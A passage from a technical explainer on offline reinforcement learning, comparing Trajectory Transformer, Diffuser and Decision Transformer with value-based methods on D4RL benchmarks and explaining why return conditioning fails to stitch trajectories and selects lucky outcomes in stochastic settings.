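But the search can choose only from what it samples. An and Zhou (2026), in *DPDP*, tested a related procedure that samples candidate actions from a network trained on the log and picks the one with the highest estimated value. They note that finding a useful but unlikely action may take many samples, and that the search will never find an action the network cannot produce. Taking more samples can also make the choice worse, because the value estimates are too high for some actions and a larger set is more likely to include one. A wider beam may therefore weaken the protection that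 sampling provides.

### Whose return-to-go?

The model learns to predict returns-to-go from the log, so its predictions estimate what the dispatchers went on to earn. In the example, the dispatchers took the tunnel from the station half the time, earning 15 from there on, and the avenue the other half, earning 9, so the model predicts 12. But the planner would take the tunnel every time, so its return from the station is 15. The first round of the search undervalued the station. The second round corrected this because it reached the point where the two streets divide, but the search cannot correct for choices beyond its horizon.

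Sometimes the correction comes too late. If the dispatchers had taken the tunnel only one time in ten, the model would predict 9.6 for the station. The station's score would then be 6.6, below the park's 7, so the program would drop it in the first round and miss the best route, even though that route is in the log.

Janner and colleagues accept this because the behaviour policy's returns are easy to learn. The model only has to predict recorded totals, without bootstrapping, whereas estimating the planner's own return would require dynamic programming. The estimates also only guide the search, so they don't need to be as accurate as they would in a method that chooses actions by value alone.

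### How far ahead the predictions hold

Janner and colleagues tested the model's predictions on a simulated humanoid robot. They trained the model on trajectories from one skilled policy and had it predict 100 steps. The predicted movements looked the same as real ones. They compared the model with the one from PETS, a leading planning algorithm, which uses a group of ordinary networks to predict one step at a time. However they tuned the PETS model, its predictions stayed accurate for no more than a few dozen steps. Each prediction started from the previous one, so errors accumulated until the humanoid moved in physically implausible ways.

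"Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem" also tests the model's predictions by sampling 1000 futures from one starting point and measuring how much probability they give to the states in recorded trajectories held out of training. Over long horizons, the Trajectory Transformer did much better than a feedforward model that predicts one step at a time. It did about as well when it could see only one past step, so the longer history does not explain the gain. The paper attributes the gain to the network's architecture and to predicting each state one number at a time. The history mattered more when each number of the state was hidden with a probability of one half.

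These tests measured how well the model predicts trajectories from the policy that produced its training data. A planner is meant to depart from that policy, so it may reach states that are rare in the data, where the predictions could be worse.

### Benchmark scores

D4RL is a public collection of logs for offline reinforcement learning. Its "medium" logs come from a half-trained policy, its "medium-replay" logs contain the experience such a policy gathered during training, and its "medium-expert" logs mix half-trained and expert behaviour. Each Trajectory Transformer score is an average over 15 runs.

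| Log | Robot | Uniform tokens | Quantile tokens | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | HalfCheetah | 40.8 | 95.0 | 86.8 |
| Medium-expert | Hopper | 106.0 | 110.0 | 107.6 |
| Medium-expert | Walker | 91.0 | 101.9 | 108.1 |
| Medium | HalfCheetah | 44.0 | 46.9 | 42.6 |
| Medium | Hopper | 67.4 | 61.1 | 67.6 |
| Medium | Walker | 81.3 | 79.0 | 74.0 |
| Medium-replay | HalfCheetah | 44.1 | 41.9 | 36.6 |
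| Medium-replay | Hopper | 99.4 | 91.5 | 82.7 |
| Medium-replay | Walker | 79.4 | 82.6 | 66.6 |
| Average | | 72.6 | 78.9 | 74.7 |

Almost all of the gap between the two kinds of token comes from one log, HalfCheetah medium-expert, where the robot's speeds vary so widely that uniform tokens are too coarse to reproduce the expert's movements. Without that log, uniform tokens average 76.6 and quantile tokens 76.9. About four-fifths of the quantile version's lead over the Decision Transformer comes from the three medium-replay logs, where the quality of the behaviour varies most. Plain imitation averaged 47.7 across all the logs.

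AntMaze is harder because a four-legged robot has to cross a maze and receives a reward only at the goal. Solving the task requires stitching together trajectories that earned no reward, so the behaviour policy's return-to-go is too uninformative to guide the search. Janner and colleagues replaced the return-to-go with a value function from implicit Q-learning, an offline method that uses dynamic programming, and kept the rest of the search unchanged.

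| Maze and log | Trajectory Transformer with learned values | Implicit Q-learning alone | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (U-shaped) | 100.0 | 87.5 | 59.2 |
| Medium, play | 93.3 | 71.2 | 0.0 |
| Medium, diverse | 100.0 | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| Large, play | 66.7 | 39.6 | 0.0 |
| Large, diverse | 60.0 | 47.5 | 0.0 |
| Average | 84.0 | 63.2 | 11.8 |

With 15 runs per maze, the two scores for the large maze represent 10 and 9 successes, so the exact figures are rough. The lead over implicit Q-learning still appears in all five rows, although both methods use the same value function. Janner and colleagues suggest that a search guided by these values is less affected by errors in them than a policy extracted directly from them. They conclude that their method may be most practical when combined with dynamic programming.

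### Planning by denoising

Janner wrote in *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (2023) that the search algorithms used with such sequence models limit them, however accurate the predictions. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) presents Diffuser, a planner that builds the search into the model. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from examples, and it generates a new example by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps. Diffuser generates all the states and actions of a plan together in this way. A second network predicts the plan's return, and each noise-removal step also adjusts the plan to raise that prediction. The agent takes the first action and plans again. On the D4RL walking and running logs, Diffuser averaged 77.5, close to the Trajectory Transformer's 78.9. On Maze2D, where a simple agent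 crosses a maze, it averaged 119.5 against 47.0 for implicit Q-learning. When Janner, Du and colleagues used the same model only to predict outcomes for a conventional planner, it did no better than random actions.

*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists later planners that work at several time scales or stitch trajectories together. *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (2025) reports higher scores from alternating between a planner and a separate model of the environment, which keeps plans closer to the data. For *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (2025), Lu, Han and colleagues trained over 6,000 diffusion models and found that nudging is often unnecessary. It can work better to generate many plans without nudging and use a separate network to pick the best, which is close to how the Trajectory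 Transformer chooses. The planner from this study averaged 163.6 on Maze2D and 83.2 on the medium and large AntMaze tasks. The network that picks the plan learns from recorded returns without dynamic programming, so perhaps long plans can make up for part of what the return-to-go lacks.

By 2026 these planners were competitive but not clearly ahead. An and Zhou compared one with a diffusion policy, which chooses only the next action and learns from a value function. The policy scored 88.8 against the planner's 83.4 on the walking and running logs, and the two were about level on AntMaze (81.4 and 81.2) and Maze2D (158.2 and 159.5). An and Zhou then used the policy's preferences to choose the actions that carry out the plan. The best versions of this combination reached 85.7 on AntMaze and 168.9 on Maze2D, but 84.5 on walking and running, below the policy alone.

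## When do these methods match reinforcement learning that estimates values?

Whether these methods match value-based reinforcement learning depends mostly on whether the logged data already contains good trajectories and on how late the rewards arrive. On the harder mazes, the Decision Transformer, which has no value function, scored zero, and the Trajectory Transformer needed a value function from dynamic programming. On other tasks, the Decision Transformer has matched or beaten value-based methods.

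### The 2021 scores

Chen and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer mainly with conservative Q-learning, an offline form of Q-learning that keeps its value estimates low to avoid overrating actions missing from the log. They also compared it with behaviour cloning, which imitates everything in a log, good or bad. For the Atari games, they used 500,000 of the 50 million steps recorded while a Q-learning agent was training.

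| Game | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

On this scale, where a professional player scores 100, no method learned to play Seaquest, and conservative Q-learning scored far higher than the other methods on Qbert. The Decision Transformer's lead on Breakout is uncertain because it comes from only three training runs, whose scores had a standard deviation of 97.5.

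On the nine D4RL walking and running datasets, the Decision Transformer had an average score of 74.7, compared with 63.9 for conservative Q-learning and 46.4 for behaviour cloning. It scored higher than conservative Q-learning on five of the datasets and lower on the other four.

That average lead reversed when both methods were retrained. Chen and colleagues had taken the scores for conservative Q-learning from its original paper. In *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) trained both methods themselves on the same robots and the same three kinds of log, with five runs each. Conservative Q-learning averaged 83.6 and the Decision Transformer 77.5. The Decision Transformer's score had hardly changed since 2021, so the reversal came almost entirely from higher scores for conservative Q-learning.

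### Imitating only the best trajectories

Chen and colleagues also asked whether their model was doing more than imitating the best episodes in the log. To test this, they invented percentile behaviour cloning, which ranks the episodes by return, keeps a top fraction such as 10%, and trains an ordinary imitator on those, with no target return. Luck can affect which episodes are kept, as it can for the store of best episodes in upside-down reinforcement learning.

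The Decision Transformer paper tested imitation of only the highest-return episodes on the medium and medium-replay logs of the three walking robots and of Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its tip to a target. Imitating the whole log gave an average score of 39.5, the top 40% gave 49.4, the top 25% gave 52.7 and the top 10% gave 56.7. The paper reports an average of 56.1 for the Decision Transformer, although its eight scores average 54.9. Either way, imitating the top 10% worked about as well as the transformer.

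Nearly all of the gain from filtering came from the medium-replay logs, whose quality varies most. On HalfCheetah, a policy trained on the top 10% of episodes in such a log scored 40.8, while one trained on the whole log scored 4.3. Filtering made little difference on the medium logs, which come from one steady policy.

Filtering worked poorly on Atari. The best tenth of the log is only 50,000 steps, and imitating it scored 28.5 on Breakout and 2.5 on Pong, while the Decision Transformer scored 267.5 and 106.1. A network that has to interpret screen images presumably learns something from bad episodes too.

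Chen and colleagues treated percentile cloning as a diagnostic rather than a realistic rival, because finding the best percentage requires testing the resulting policies in the environment. But someone also has to choose the Decision Transformer's target return. For the simulated robots, expert scores guided that choice, and a log may not include such scores.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, analysed return conditioning and filtering mathematically and found that the amount of data each needs grows at a similar rate. Return conditioning learns from all the trajectories and filtering from only a fraction, but the return-conditioned network has to learn what to do for every return, when the operator wants only the highest. The researchers expect return conditioning to do better where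 low-return trajectories still contain useful information about how to act, which fits the Atari results.

### Does it take a transformer?

*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021), short for "reinforcement learning via supervised learning", replaced the transformer with a two-layer feedforward network. The network predicts the action from the current state and a desired outcome, without any history. The paper tested it on the walking robots, AntMaze, a simulated kitchen where a robot arm has to complete several chores, and a set of goal-reaching tasks with logs from a random policy. It was competitive with both transformers and value-based methods in each group, but value-based methods did better on the walking robots' logs from a random policy.

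The result contradicted two earlier papers. Kumar and colleagues had found that plain return conditioning on a fixed log did no better than imitation, and Chen and colleagues had found that a feedforward network did worse than their transformer on Atari. Emmons and colleagues think network size may explain part of the disagreement. A return-conditioned network must represent good, mediocre and bad policies at once, so it needs more capacity than a network that learns one policy, and their best networks were generally larger than is usual in the field. Their tasks also differ from Atari because the states are short lists of numbers instead of screen images, so a transformer may still be worth the extra computation on images.

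Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, helped on the kitchen tasks but hurt on one of the Hopper logs and in one of the mazes. Emmons and colleagues hoped to choose such settings by measuring the prediction error on held-out trajectories, which needs no new interaction, but that error did not reliably predict how well the agent performed. They therefore advise testing settings in the environment, which an engineer with only a log cannot do.

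In AntMaze, which other researchers had designed to require stitching, the small network of Emmons and colleagues beat every method based on dynamic programming that they tried. They labelled its training examples with a place to reach instead of a return. A robot that wanders into a corridor and never finds the exit has a return of 0, but its path is still an example of how to reach the corridor, so labelling by place gives many more useful examples. Labelling by place also requires the engineer to know what the reward is for, whereas the usual setting supplies only the recorded rewards. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained a similar small network with returns as labels, and in AntMaze it fell far behind the methods based on dynamic programming.

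*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) accepts that a small network can outperform transformers with a fraction of the computation, but points out that nobody had thoroughly evaluated any of these methods in stochastic environments. The D4RL tasks are deterministic, so their scores do not measure how well a method handles chance outcomes.

### Rewards that arrive late

Return conditioning compares best with value-based methods when rewards arrive late. Its training labels, as in upside-down reinforcement learning, already contain the total reward, whereas a value-based method has to pass the reward back step by step.

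Chen and colleagues moved all the reward in three Hopper datasets to the last step of each episode. Conservative Q-learning's scores fell from 111.0, 58.0 and 48.6 to 9.0, 5.2 and 2.0, while the Decision Transformer's scores fell by at most 7 points.

Chen and colleagues also built a small game in which the agent has to pick up a key in the first room, cross an empty second room and reach a door in the third. The agent earns one point at the door only if it has the key. After training on 10,000 random trajectories, the Decision Transformer succeeded in 94.6% of episodes and conservative Q-learning in 13.3%. Cloning only the successful trajectories did just as well, at 95.1%. When they had the transformer predict the return too, its estimate of the chance of success changed with events in the episode. It had learned something close to a value function, though for the random policy that generated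 the training data.

Bhargava and colleagues repeated the late-reward test on all nine walking logs and added Robomimic, a benchmark in which a robot arm manipulates objects. They concluded that the Decision Transformer is the better choice when rewards are sparse or the data is poor. For long tasks and logs of human demonstrations, they preferred both the Decision Transformer and behaviour cloning to conservative Q-learning. They favoured conservative Q-learning when the data is poor and the environment is highly stochastic. Their comparison did not include percentile cloning.

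In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) added filtered behaviour cloning, which trains only on selected trajectories, and otherwise followed the same design. They kept the 10% of trajectories with the highest returns for the walking robots and the successful trajectories for the arm.

| Study | Task | Reward arrives | Decision Transformer | Filtered cloning | Conservative Q-learning | Plain cloning |
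|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhargava and colleagues | walking robots | at every step | 77.5 | not tested | 83.6 | 38.7 |
| Bhargava and colleagues | walking robots | at the end | 76.6 | not tested | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| Bhargava and colleagues | robot arm | at every step | 89.6 | not tested | 35.2 | 57.2 |
| Bhargava and colleagues | robot arm | at the end | 88.2 | not tested | 30.0 | 57.2 |
| Omori and colleagues | walking robots | at the end | 75.4 | 78.2 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
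| Omori and colleagues | robot arm | at the end | 86 | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Filtered cloning beat the Decision Transformer on seven of the nine walking logs. Its average lead of 2.8 points is small compared with the variation between training runs, and it comes from the medium-replay logs (69.4 against 58.8). The Decision Transformer was slightly ahead on the medium logs, so the overall result is closer to a tie than a win for cloning. However, the Decision Transformer took about three times as long to train and had about twice as many parameters.

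Omori and colleagues explain this by pointing out that when the only reward comes at the end, the return-to-go stays the same throughout the episode and only marks the trajectory as good or bad, which is the same information that filtering uses. They also trained a Decision Transformer on the filtered logs. It scored 72.9 on the walking robots, a little below the one trained on all the logs, which suggests that the transformer learns something useful from the poor trajectories. They ran no experiments with rewards at every step, but argue from earlier studies that the Decision Transformer is not the best choice there either.

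*A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Caunhye and Jeewa, 2025) compares the methods on one robot, the four-legged Ant, walking in the open. Caunhye and Jeewa ran each method four times on each of four logged datasets, first with the normal rewards and then with a single point for each trajectory whose return was in the top quarter.

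| Log | Rewards | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | Implicit Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | normal | 88.0 | 99.5 | 95.5 |
| Medium-replay | normal | 88.1 | 93.0 | 97.5 |
| Medium-expert | normal | 90.2 | 107.0 | 124.2 |
| Expert | normal | 122.5 | 122.0 | 125.2 |
| Medium | one point for the top quarter | 87.9 | 91.6 | 84.5 |
| Medium-replay | one point for the top quarter | 66.3 | 72.0 | 42.1 |
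| Medium-expert | one point for the top quarter | 120.6 | 103.4 | 86.0 |
| Expert | one point for the top quarter | 119.3 | 120.5 | 120.6 |

With normal rewards, implicit Q-learning averaged 110.6 and the Decision Transformer 97.2. With the single-point reward, the Decision Transformer scored 98.5 and conservative Q-learning 96.9, while implicit Q-learning fell to 83.3. The Decision Transformer's scores varied less between runs, but it took 7.5 hours to train, compared with 5 for conservative Q-learning and 2 for implicit Q-learning.

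Oddly, the Decision Transformer did much better with the cruder reward on the medium-expert log. Half of such a log is expert behaviour, so giving a single point to the top quarter of trajectories may help by picking out expert ones. The operator can then request a return of 1, whereas with normal rewards someone has to choose a good target. If that is the reason, filtered cloning might have done just as well, but Caunhye and Jeewa did not test it.

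Bhargava and colleagues also varied the amount of data. They sorted the trajectories by return, trained on the best few per cent, and then added progressively worse ones. Conservative Q-learning scored highest with about 5% of the data and the Decision Transformer with about 20%. Adding worse trajectories sometimes lowered conservative Q-learning's score but never the Decision Transformer's, which is useful when the quality of the data is unknown.

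### Stitching

All of this concerns logs in which somebody, at some point, did the task well. Stitching matters when nobody did. Suppose the delivery robot's town has one-way streets, and a delivery earns one point. The log contains 30 trips:

| Number of trips | Route | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | depot → park | 0 |
| 10 | depot → square → garage | 0 |
| 10 | office → square → customer | 1 |

The robot now starts from the depot. Its best route goes through the square to the customer, but no trip in the log followed it. Dynamic programming finds this route by working backwards. The best street out of the square leads to the customer, so the square has value 1. Driving from the depot to the square therefore also has value 1, while driving to the park has value 0.

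A return-conditioned model learns from the totals of whole trips. Every trip from the depot earned 0, so the log has no example of earning 1 from there. If the operator requests 0, the model chooses the park or the square with equal probability. The robot has earned nothing by the time it reaches the square, so the remaining target is still 0, and every recorded trip that earned 0 from the square went on to the garage. The robot therefore never delivers the parcel, and a larger log of the same kind would not help.

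The operator could override the target, setting it to 1 when the robot reaches the square. If the model received only the present state and the target, the robot would then drive to the customer and succeed half the time. A Decision Transformer also receives the history. In the log, every trip from the depot to the square continued to the garage, so the history indicates the garage even when the target does not. Brandfonbrener and colleagues, whose example this simplifies, prove that return conditioning cannot stitch in general, even with unlimited data.

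Their proof does not cover the possibility that a neural network might predict good actions even for a request outside what the log contains. They tested this in simulation with a point that must move around a wall to a goal. In the easier log, some trajectories move upwards from the starting area, and others run from the left side to the goal. The small network of Emmons and colleagues nearly matched the methods based on dynamic programming. The Decision Transformer failed completely, because in every recorded trajectory from the starting area the point continued to the top.

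When Brandfonbrener and colleagues made the log harder by adding trajectories that go from the starting area to the right, the small network failed too. They conclude that it had never stitched trajectories together. Given an unfamiliar request, it did what most trajectories did, which in the easier log happened to lead towards the goal. The history that helped so much on Pong hurts performance here.

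### Shortest paths from random walks

Chen and colleagues open their paper with an experiment that appears to show the opposite. An agent moves between the 20 nodes of a fixed graph and loses one point per step until it reaches a goal node, so the shortest path has the highest return. The log contains 1,000 random walks of 10 steps each. In this experiment the transformer predicts returns-to-go as well as actions, and it generates its own target return at every node.

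Left alone, it would propose typical returns and walk about as badly as the log. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply its predictions by a prior, a fixed preference for short paths:

P(k steps to the goal) ∝ P_model(k steps | history) × (T + 1 − k)¹⁰

Here T is the maximum length, 10. Suppose that, from some node, the model predicts a 5% chance that a random walk reaches the goal in two steps and a 20% chance that it does so in five. The prior multiplies the first probability by 9¹⁰ and the second by 6¹⁰, a ratio of about 58 to 1. This makes the two-step path about 14 times as likely as the five-step one, and the model then predicts the action that fits the two-step path.

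The resulting paths were close to the shortest possible. Most were segments of recorded walks, but 15.8% were not, so the model had joined pieces of different walks.

The demonstration works because the graph is deterministic. If one random walk went from a node to the goal in two steps, any agent can repeat it, however rarely it happened. The best recorded outcome is therefore achievable, and strongly favouring it does no harm. In a stochastic environment, the same preference would favour actions that led to good outcomes by luck.

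Chen and colleagues present this as improvement without dynamic programming. Their approach skips the backward calculation but keeps the other half of dynamic programming, which is to prefer the best option at every state. The researchers supplied that preference by hand, as a prior that their model did not use in the other experiments. With the prior, the agent comes close to planning because it compares predicted outcomes before it moves, although it compares only path lengths and does not predict the nodes along the way.

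Choosing a new target at every node allows the stitching, but each choice depends only on the agent's present position. In the town with one-way streets, the prior would send the robot from the square to the customer if it got to the square, but at the depot the model would still find only returns of zero. This weakness doesn't show in the 20-node graph because 10,000 random steps cover it so thoroughly. If each node has about two links leading out, as Chen and colleagues' settings roughly imply, a random walk follows any particular three-step path one time in eight, so most short paths occur whole in the log, whereas a particular 20-step path would occur about once in a million walks.

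### A log of 10^(H/2) trajectories

Brandfonbrener and colleagues turned this into an example where return conditioning needs an impossible amount of data even though the environment is deterministic. Suppose a delivery robot works a shift of H steps and first chooses between two streets. At each step on the chosen street, the right action earns 1 point if the street is the good one and half a point if it is the poor one. A wrong action ends the robot's earnings for the shift. In the log, the drivers chose each street half the time. They took the right action one time in ten on the good street and one time in two on the poor one.

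For any whole number k below H/2, earning k points takes k right actions in a row on the good street, with a probability of about 0.1ᵏ, or 2k right actions on the poor street, with a probability of about 0.5²ᵏ = 0.25ᵏ. Most shifts that earned k points were therefore on the poor street, and the imbalance grows with k. At k = 5, the poor street is nearly 100 times as likely as the good one. If an operator raises the target step by step, checking that the log still contains such returns, the robot becomes increasingly likely to choose the poor street.

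Only a requested return above H/2 rules out the poor street, because nobody can earn that much there. But the probability that a recorded shift earned that much is at most 10^(−H/2). For a shift of H = 20 steps, it would take about ten billion recorded shifts to get one example.

Dynamic programming needs one record of each action in each state. Half of the shifts start on the good street, and a tenth of those begin with the right action, so about one shift in 20 provides that record. From it, the algorithm learns that the action earns 1 point and leaves the robot where it can do the same again. It then calculates that the good street is worth 1 point with one step left, 2 points with two steps left, and so on. Longer shifts require more arithmetic but no more data, provided the street behaves the same way at every step.

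The same paper proves when return conditioning does succeed. With unlimited data in a deterministic environment, it finds the best policy if the operator requests exactly the best achievable return and some recorded trajectories achieved it. For a finite log, the expected return falls short of that ideal by at most

(C / α) · H² · √(2L)

where L is the prediction error that remains after training, H is the length of the episode and C limits how much more often the new policy visits any state than the log does. The term α is the smallest probability, over all states, that a recorded trajectory passing through the state went on to earn the requested return. It is the term that can shrink exponentially, as on the good street. The corresponding guarantee for dynamic programming has no α. It does need assumptions about how well the network can represent values that are harder to interpret, and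 value-based methods are often unstable in practice.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues looked for the same effect in a simulated task where a point moves across a plane. The reward is 1 for each step in the goal area and −1 for each step in a surrounding ring. In a log of 100 random walks, nearly every walk that reached the goal spent longer in the ring than in the goal area, so hardly any had a positive return. The return-conditioned methods learned nothing useful from this log. When the reward was changed to rise gradually towards the goal, these methods did well, though implicit Q-learning still did better.

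The reverse happened with a simulated hand that turns a pen. Trained on 25 human demonstrations, the Decision Transformer beat both value-based methods. The demonstrations were good but covered few situations, so dynamic programming had little varied data to learn from. The value-based methods' performance recovered with 5,000 expert trajectories.

### Putting the values back

Return conditioning has no calculation that runs across trajectories, so most methods for improving stitching add one. The Q-learning Decision Transformer first runs Q-learning on the log, then replaces the recorded returns-to-go with the learned values. In the town example, the ten trips from the depot to the square would get the label 1 at the depot instead of 0, and requesting a return of 1 would produce the right turn. Model-based return conditioning adds trajectories instead. It learns a model of the environment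 from the log, simulates new trips and trains on the good ones, which could include a trip from the depot through the square to the customer.

According to Caunhye and Jeewa, Elastic Decision Transformer adapts to sequences of varying length. A shorter history could help at the square, where the model does better if it ignores that the robot came from the depot. *Waypoint Transformer* (2023) gives the network generated intermediate targets, which can be much closer than the final goal.

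Other researchers keep the transformer and add estimated values to its training. Omori and colleagues, who see little use for the plain Decision Transformer, point to one of these, QT, as a real improvement. During training, QT also rewards the transformer for choosing actions with high estimated values. Ni, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *DT-JEPA*, list scores for QT and for VDT, another value-guided variant. They set them beside TD3-BC, a value-based method from 2021 that also penalises departures from the log. The averages over their logs are:

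| Logs | TD3-BC | VDT | QT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (nine logs) | 77.7 | 82.2 | 86.7 |
| AntMaze, small and medium (four logs) | 40.2 | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| Maze2D (three logs) | 53.4 | 77.1 | 90.8 |

On the walking and running logs, QT scored well above the 74.7 that Chen and colleagues reported for the original Decision Transformer. But TD3-BC is a weak baseline in mazes. On the two medium AntMaze logs, QT scored 19.8 and 56.2, while implicit Q-learning scored at least 70 on both in the Trajectory Transformer paper's comparison. Differences between the studies are unlikely to explain the gap of about 50 points on the first log. Ni and colleagues also list LSDT, a transformer that models both long-range and local patterns in a trajectory. It averaged 76.9 on the four AntMaze logs, above QT, but only 13.1 on Maze2D.

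## Why does asking for a high return select luck?

The one-way streets and the long shifts make return conditioning fail in towns where chance plays no part. Chance causes a separate problem that more data does not fix. When an operator requests a high return, the model predicts the actions found in recorded episodes that earned it. In a stochastic environment, some of those episodes earned it by luck, so the agent can take the same actions and still get a lower return.

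### The policy that perfect training yields

Suppose the delivery robot has a log of 300 trips from the depot. Boats raise the bridge on half the days, and the streets around the market are empty on one day in ten.

| Route | Trips | Trips that earned 15 | Other trips | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 200 | 100 | 100, earning 3 each | 9 |
| Market | 100 | 10 | 90, earning 11 each | 11.4 |

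The training loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the frequencies in the log. The log contains 110 trips that earned 15, and 100 of them went over the bridge. A perfectly trained network therefore picks the bridge about 91% of the time (100/110) when the operator requests 15, even though the market earns 2.4 points more on average.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues write this calculation as a general formula. For a state s, an action a and a requested return f, the network's policy is

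π(a | s, f) = β(a | s) × P(f | s, a) / P(f | s)

Here β(a | s) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s, P(f | s, a) is the probability that the return is then exactly f, and P(f | s) is the probability of earning f from that state, whichever action the dispatchers take. For the bridge, this gives 2/3 × 1/2 ÷ 110/300, which is again about 0.91.

The denominator is the same for every action, so the ranking depends only on how often the dispatchers took an action and how often the requested return f followed. An action can therefore rank high because it was common. The size of an action's other returns doesn't affect the ranking. If the robot lost 100 points at a raised bridge instead of 12, the value of the bridge route would fall from 9 to −35. But the log would still contain 100 bridge trips that earned 15, so the network would still pick the bridge 91% of the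 time.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues relate the formula to distributional reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns how likely each possible return is after an action, instead of only the average return. Return conditioning uses a single point from that distribution, P(f | s, a), and ignores the rest, including all the bad outcomes.

More trips or a larger network would only bring the robot closer to this policy. A longer history would not help either, unless something in the robot's past indicated whether a boat was coming.

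Asking for a high return sometimes selects the best action even when returns depend partly on luck. Suppose two routes average 11 and 10 points, and a coin toss adds or subtracts 2 points on each. The highest return in the log is 13, which only the better route earned, so a request for 13 selects that route. Requests go wrong when returns vary more after one action than after another, because the highest returns then tend to come from the riskiest action instead of the one with the highest average.

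### A game where no request works

*You Can't Count on Luck*, by Paster, McIlraith and Ba, illustrates the problem with a game in which the player makes a single choice among three actions. The log comes from a player who chose at random.

| Action | Payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Large bet | 5 or −15, equally likely | −5 |
| Small bet | 1 or −6, equally likely | −2.5 |
| Safe choice | always 1 | 1 |

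Suppose the log contains 600 games, 200 for each action. Of these, 300 earned 1 point: all 200 safe choices and the 100 small bets that won. If the operator requests 1, the network therefore makes the small bet a third of the time and the safe choice otherwise. Its average return is 1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1, or about −0.17, although the safe choice always earns the requested 1 point.

The highest return in the log is 5. The player made the large bet in all 100 games that earned it, so requesting a return of 5 makes the network place the large bet every time and lose 5 points on average, whereas the random player lost only about 2.2.

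| Requested return | Matching games | What the network does | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 100 | large bet | −5 |
| −6 | 100 | small bet | −2.5 |
| 1 | 300 | small bet one time in three, otherwise safe | −0.17 |
| 5 | 100 | large bet | −5 |

Requesting the best result produces the same behaviour as requesting the worst. None of the four requests makes the network choose the safe action every time.

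The operator could have the agent take the most probable action instead of sampling from the network's probabilities. When asked for a return of 1, the agent would always make the safe choice. But this works only because the random player made the safe choice as often as the small bet. If the player had made the small bet more than twice as often as the safe choice, winning small bets would outnumber safe choices among the games that earned 1, and the agent would always make the small bet.

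Percentile cloning also fails. The best tenth of the 600 games consists entirely of large bets that won, so an agent that imitates those games always makes the large bet. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove almost the same guarantee for this kind of filtering as for return conditioning, and both guarantees require a nearly deterministic environment.

The outer loop of upside-down reinforcement learning could make matters worse. In this game, its store of the best episodes would gradually fill with winning large bets. The network would then train only on large bets, and the agent would lose 5 points per game on average even though every stored episode gained 5.

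Playing several rounds adds another problem, because the program subtracts each reward from the target. Suppose the operator requests 2 points over two rounds, which corresponds in the log to earning 1 point in each. One time in six, the agent makes the small bet in the first round and loses 6 points, which raises the target to 8. No round in the log earned 8 points, so the formula gives no answer. A network that generalises from the nearest return in the log would make the large bet.

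### Asking for the right number

In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) call a return-conditioned policy inconsistent if its average return differs from the return the operator requested. In their example, one action earns 100 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise, while another always earns 10. A network asked for 100 picks the gamble and averages 1. They also cite other researchers' counterexamples, in which methods that collect their own data, such as upside-down reinforcement learning, can diverge in stochastic environments.

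In this example, the operator can get the best behaviour by requesting a return of 10, since only the safe action earns it. But the operator has to know that 10 is the best average available, even though the log also contains a return of 100. Value-based methods try to estimate that average. Brandfonbrener and colleagues consider the need to know this number in advance a critical difference between return conditioning and dynamic programming, because the guarantee they cite for dynamic programming does not require knowing it.

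### Which goals can an agent reliably reach?

In the gambling log, every small bet that earned 1 was a winning bet. No strategy can produce only those games, because half of all small bets lose. *You Can't Count on Luck* generalises this to a theorem about any goal, such as a return or a final position.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, a perfectly trained model that receives the whole history, and a goal that some recorded episodes reached. A goal is "consistently achievable" if the agent reaches it every time. According to the theorem, this is true if and only if, at every step,

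P(next state | history, action) = P(next state | history, action, the episode reached the goal)

In words, knowing that an episode reached the goal must not change the odds of any chance event within it. The small bet fails this test when the goal is a return of 1, because it wins half the time across all games but every time in the games that earned 1. If the goal is instead "make the small bet", the odds of winning are one half both across all games and in those that reached the goal, and the agent can reach the goal every time.

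One direction of the proof starts from the probability of an episode, which is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and of the environment's responses. The model learned its choices from the episodes that reached the goal, so its choice probabilities match theirs. If the environment's responses in those episodes also have their usual probabilities, the whole product matches, and the agent reproduces the successful episodes in their recorded proportions. All of them reached the goal, so the agent does too. If the response probabilities differ, the agent makes the choices from the successful episodes but has ordinary luck.

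The other direction of the theorem looks too strong as stated. Suppose traffic is equally likely to send the robot to the north or the south gate of a park, and it can reach the customer from either gate by turning left. In the log, the drivers turned left half the time at the north gate and nine times in ten at the south gate. About 64% of the successful trips then went through the south gate, so knowing that a trip succeeded does change the odds of a chance event. Yet an agent trying to reach the customer would turn left at both gates and always arrive. Strictly, the goal requires only that no chance event can make it impossible to achieve. A coin toss that decides the return always rules out one of the possible returns, so the theorem's conclusion about gambling still holds.

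Most quantities that engineers use as goals, including returns and final states, depend partly on chance. The paper's method, ESPER, instead conditions on an estimate of the average return of a way of acting, because that average does not depend on chance.

### Results on three games of chance

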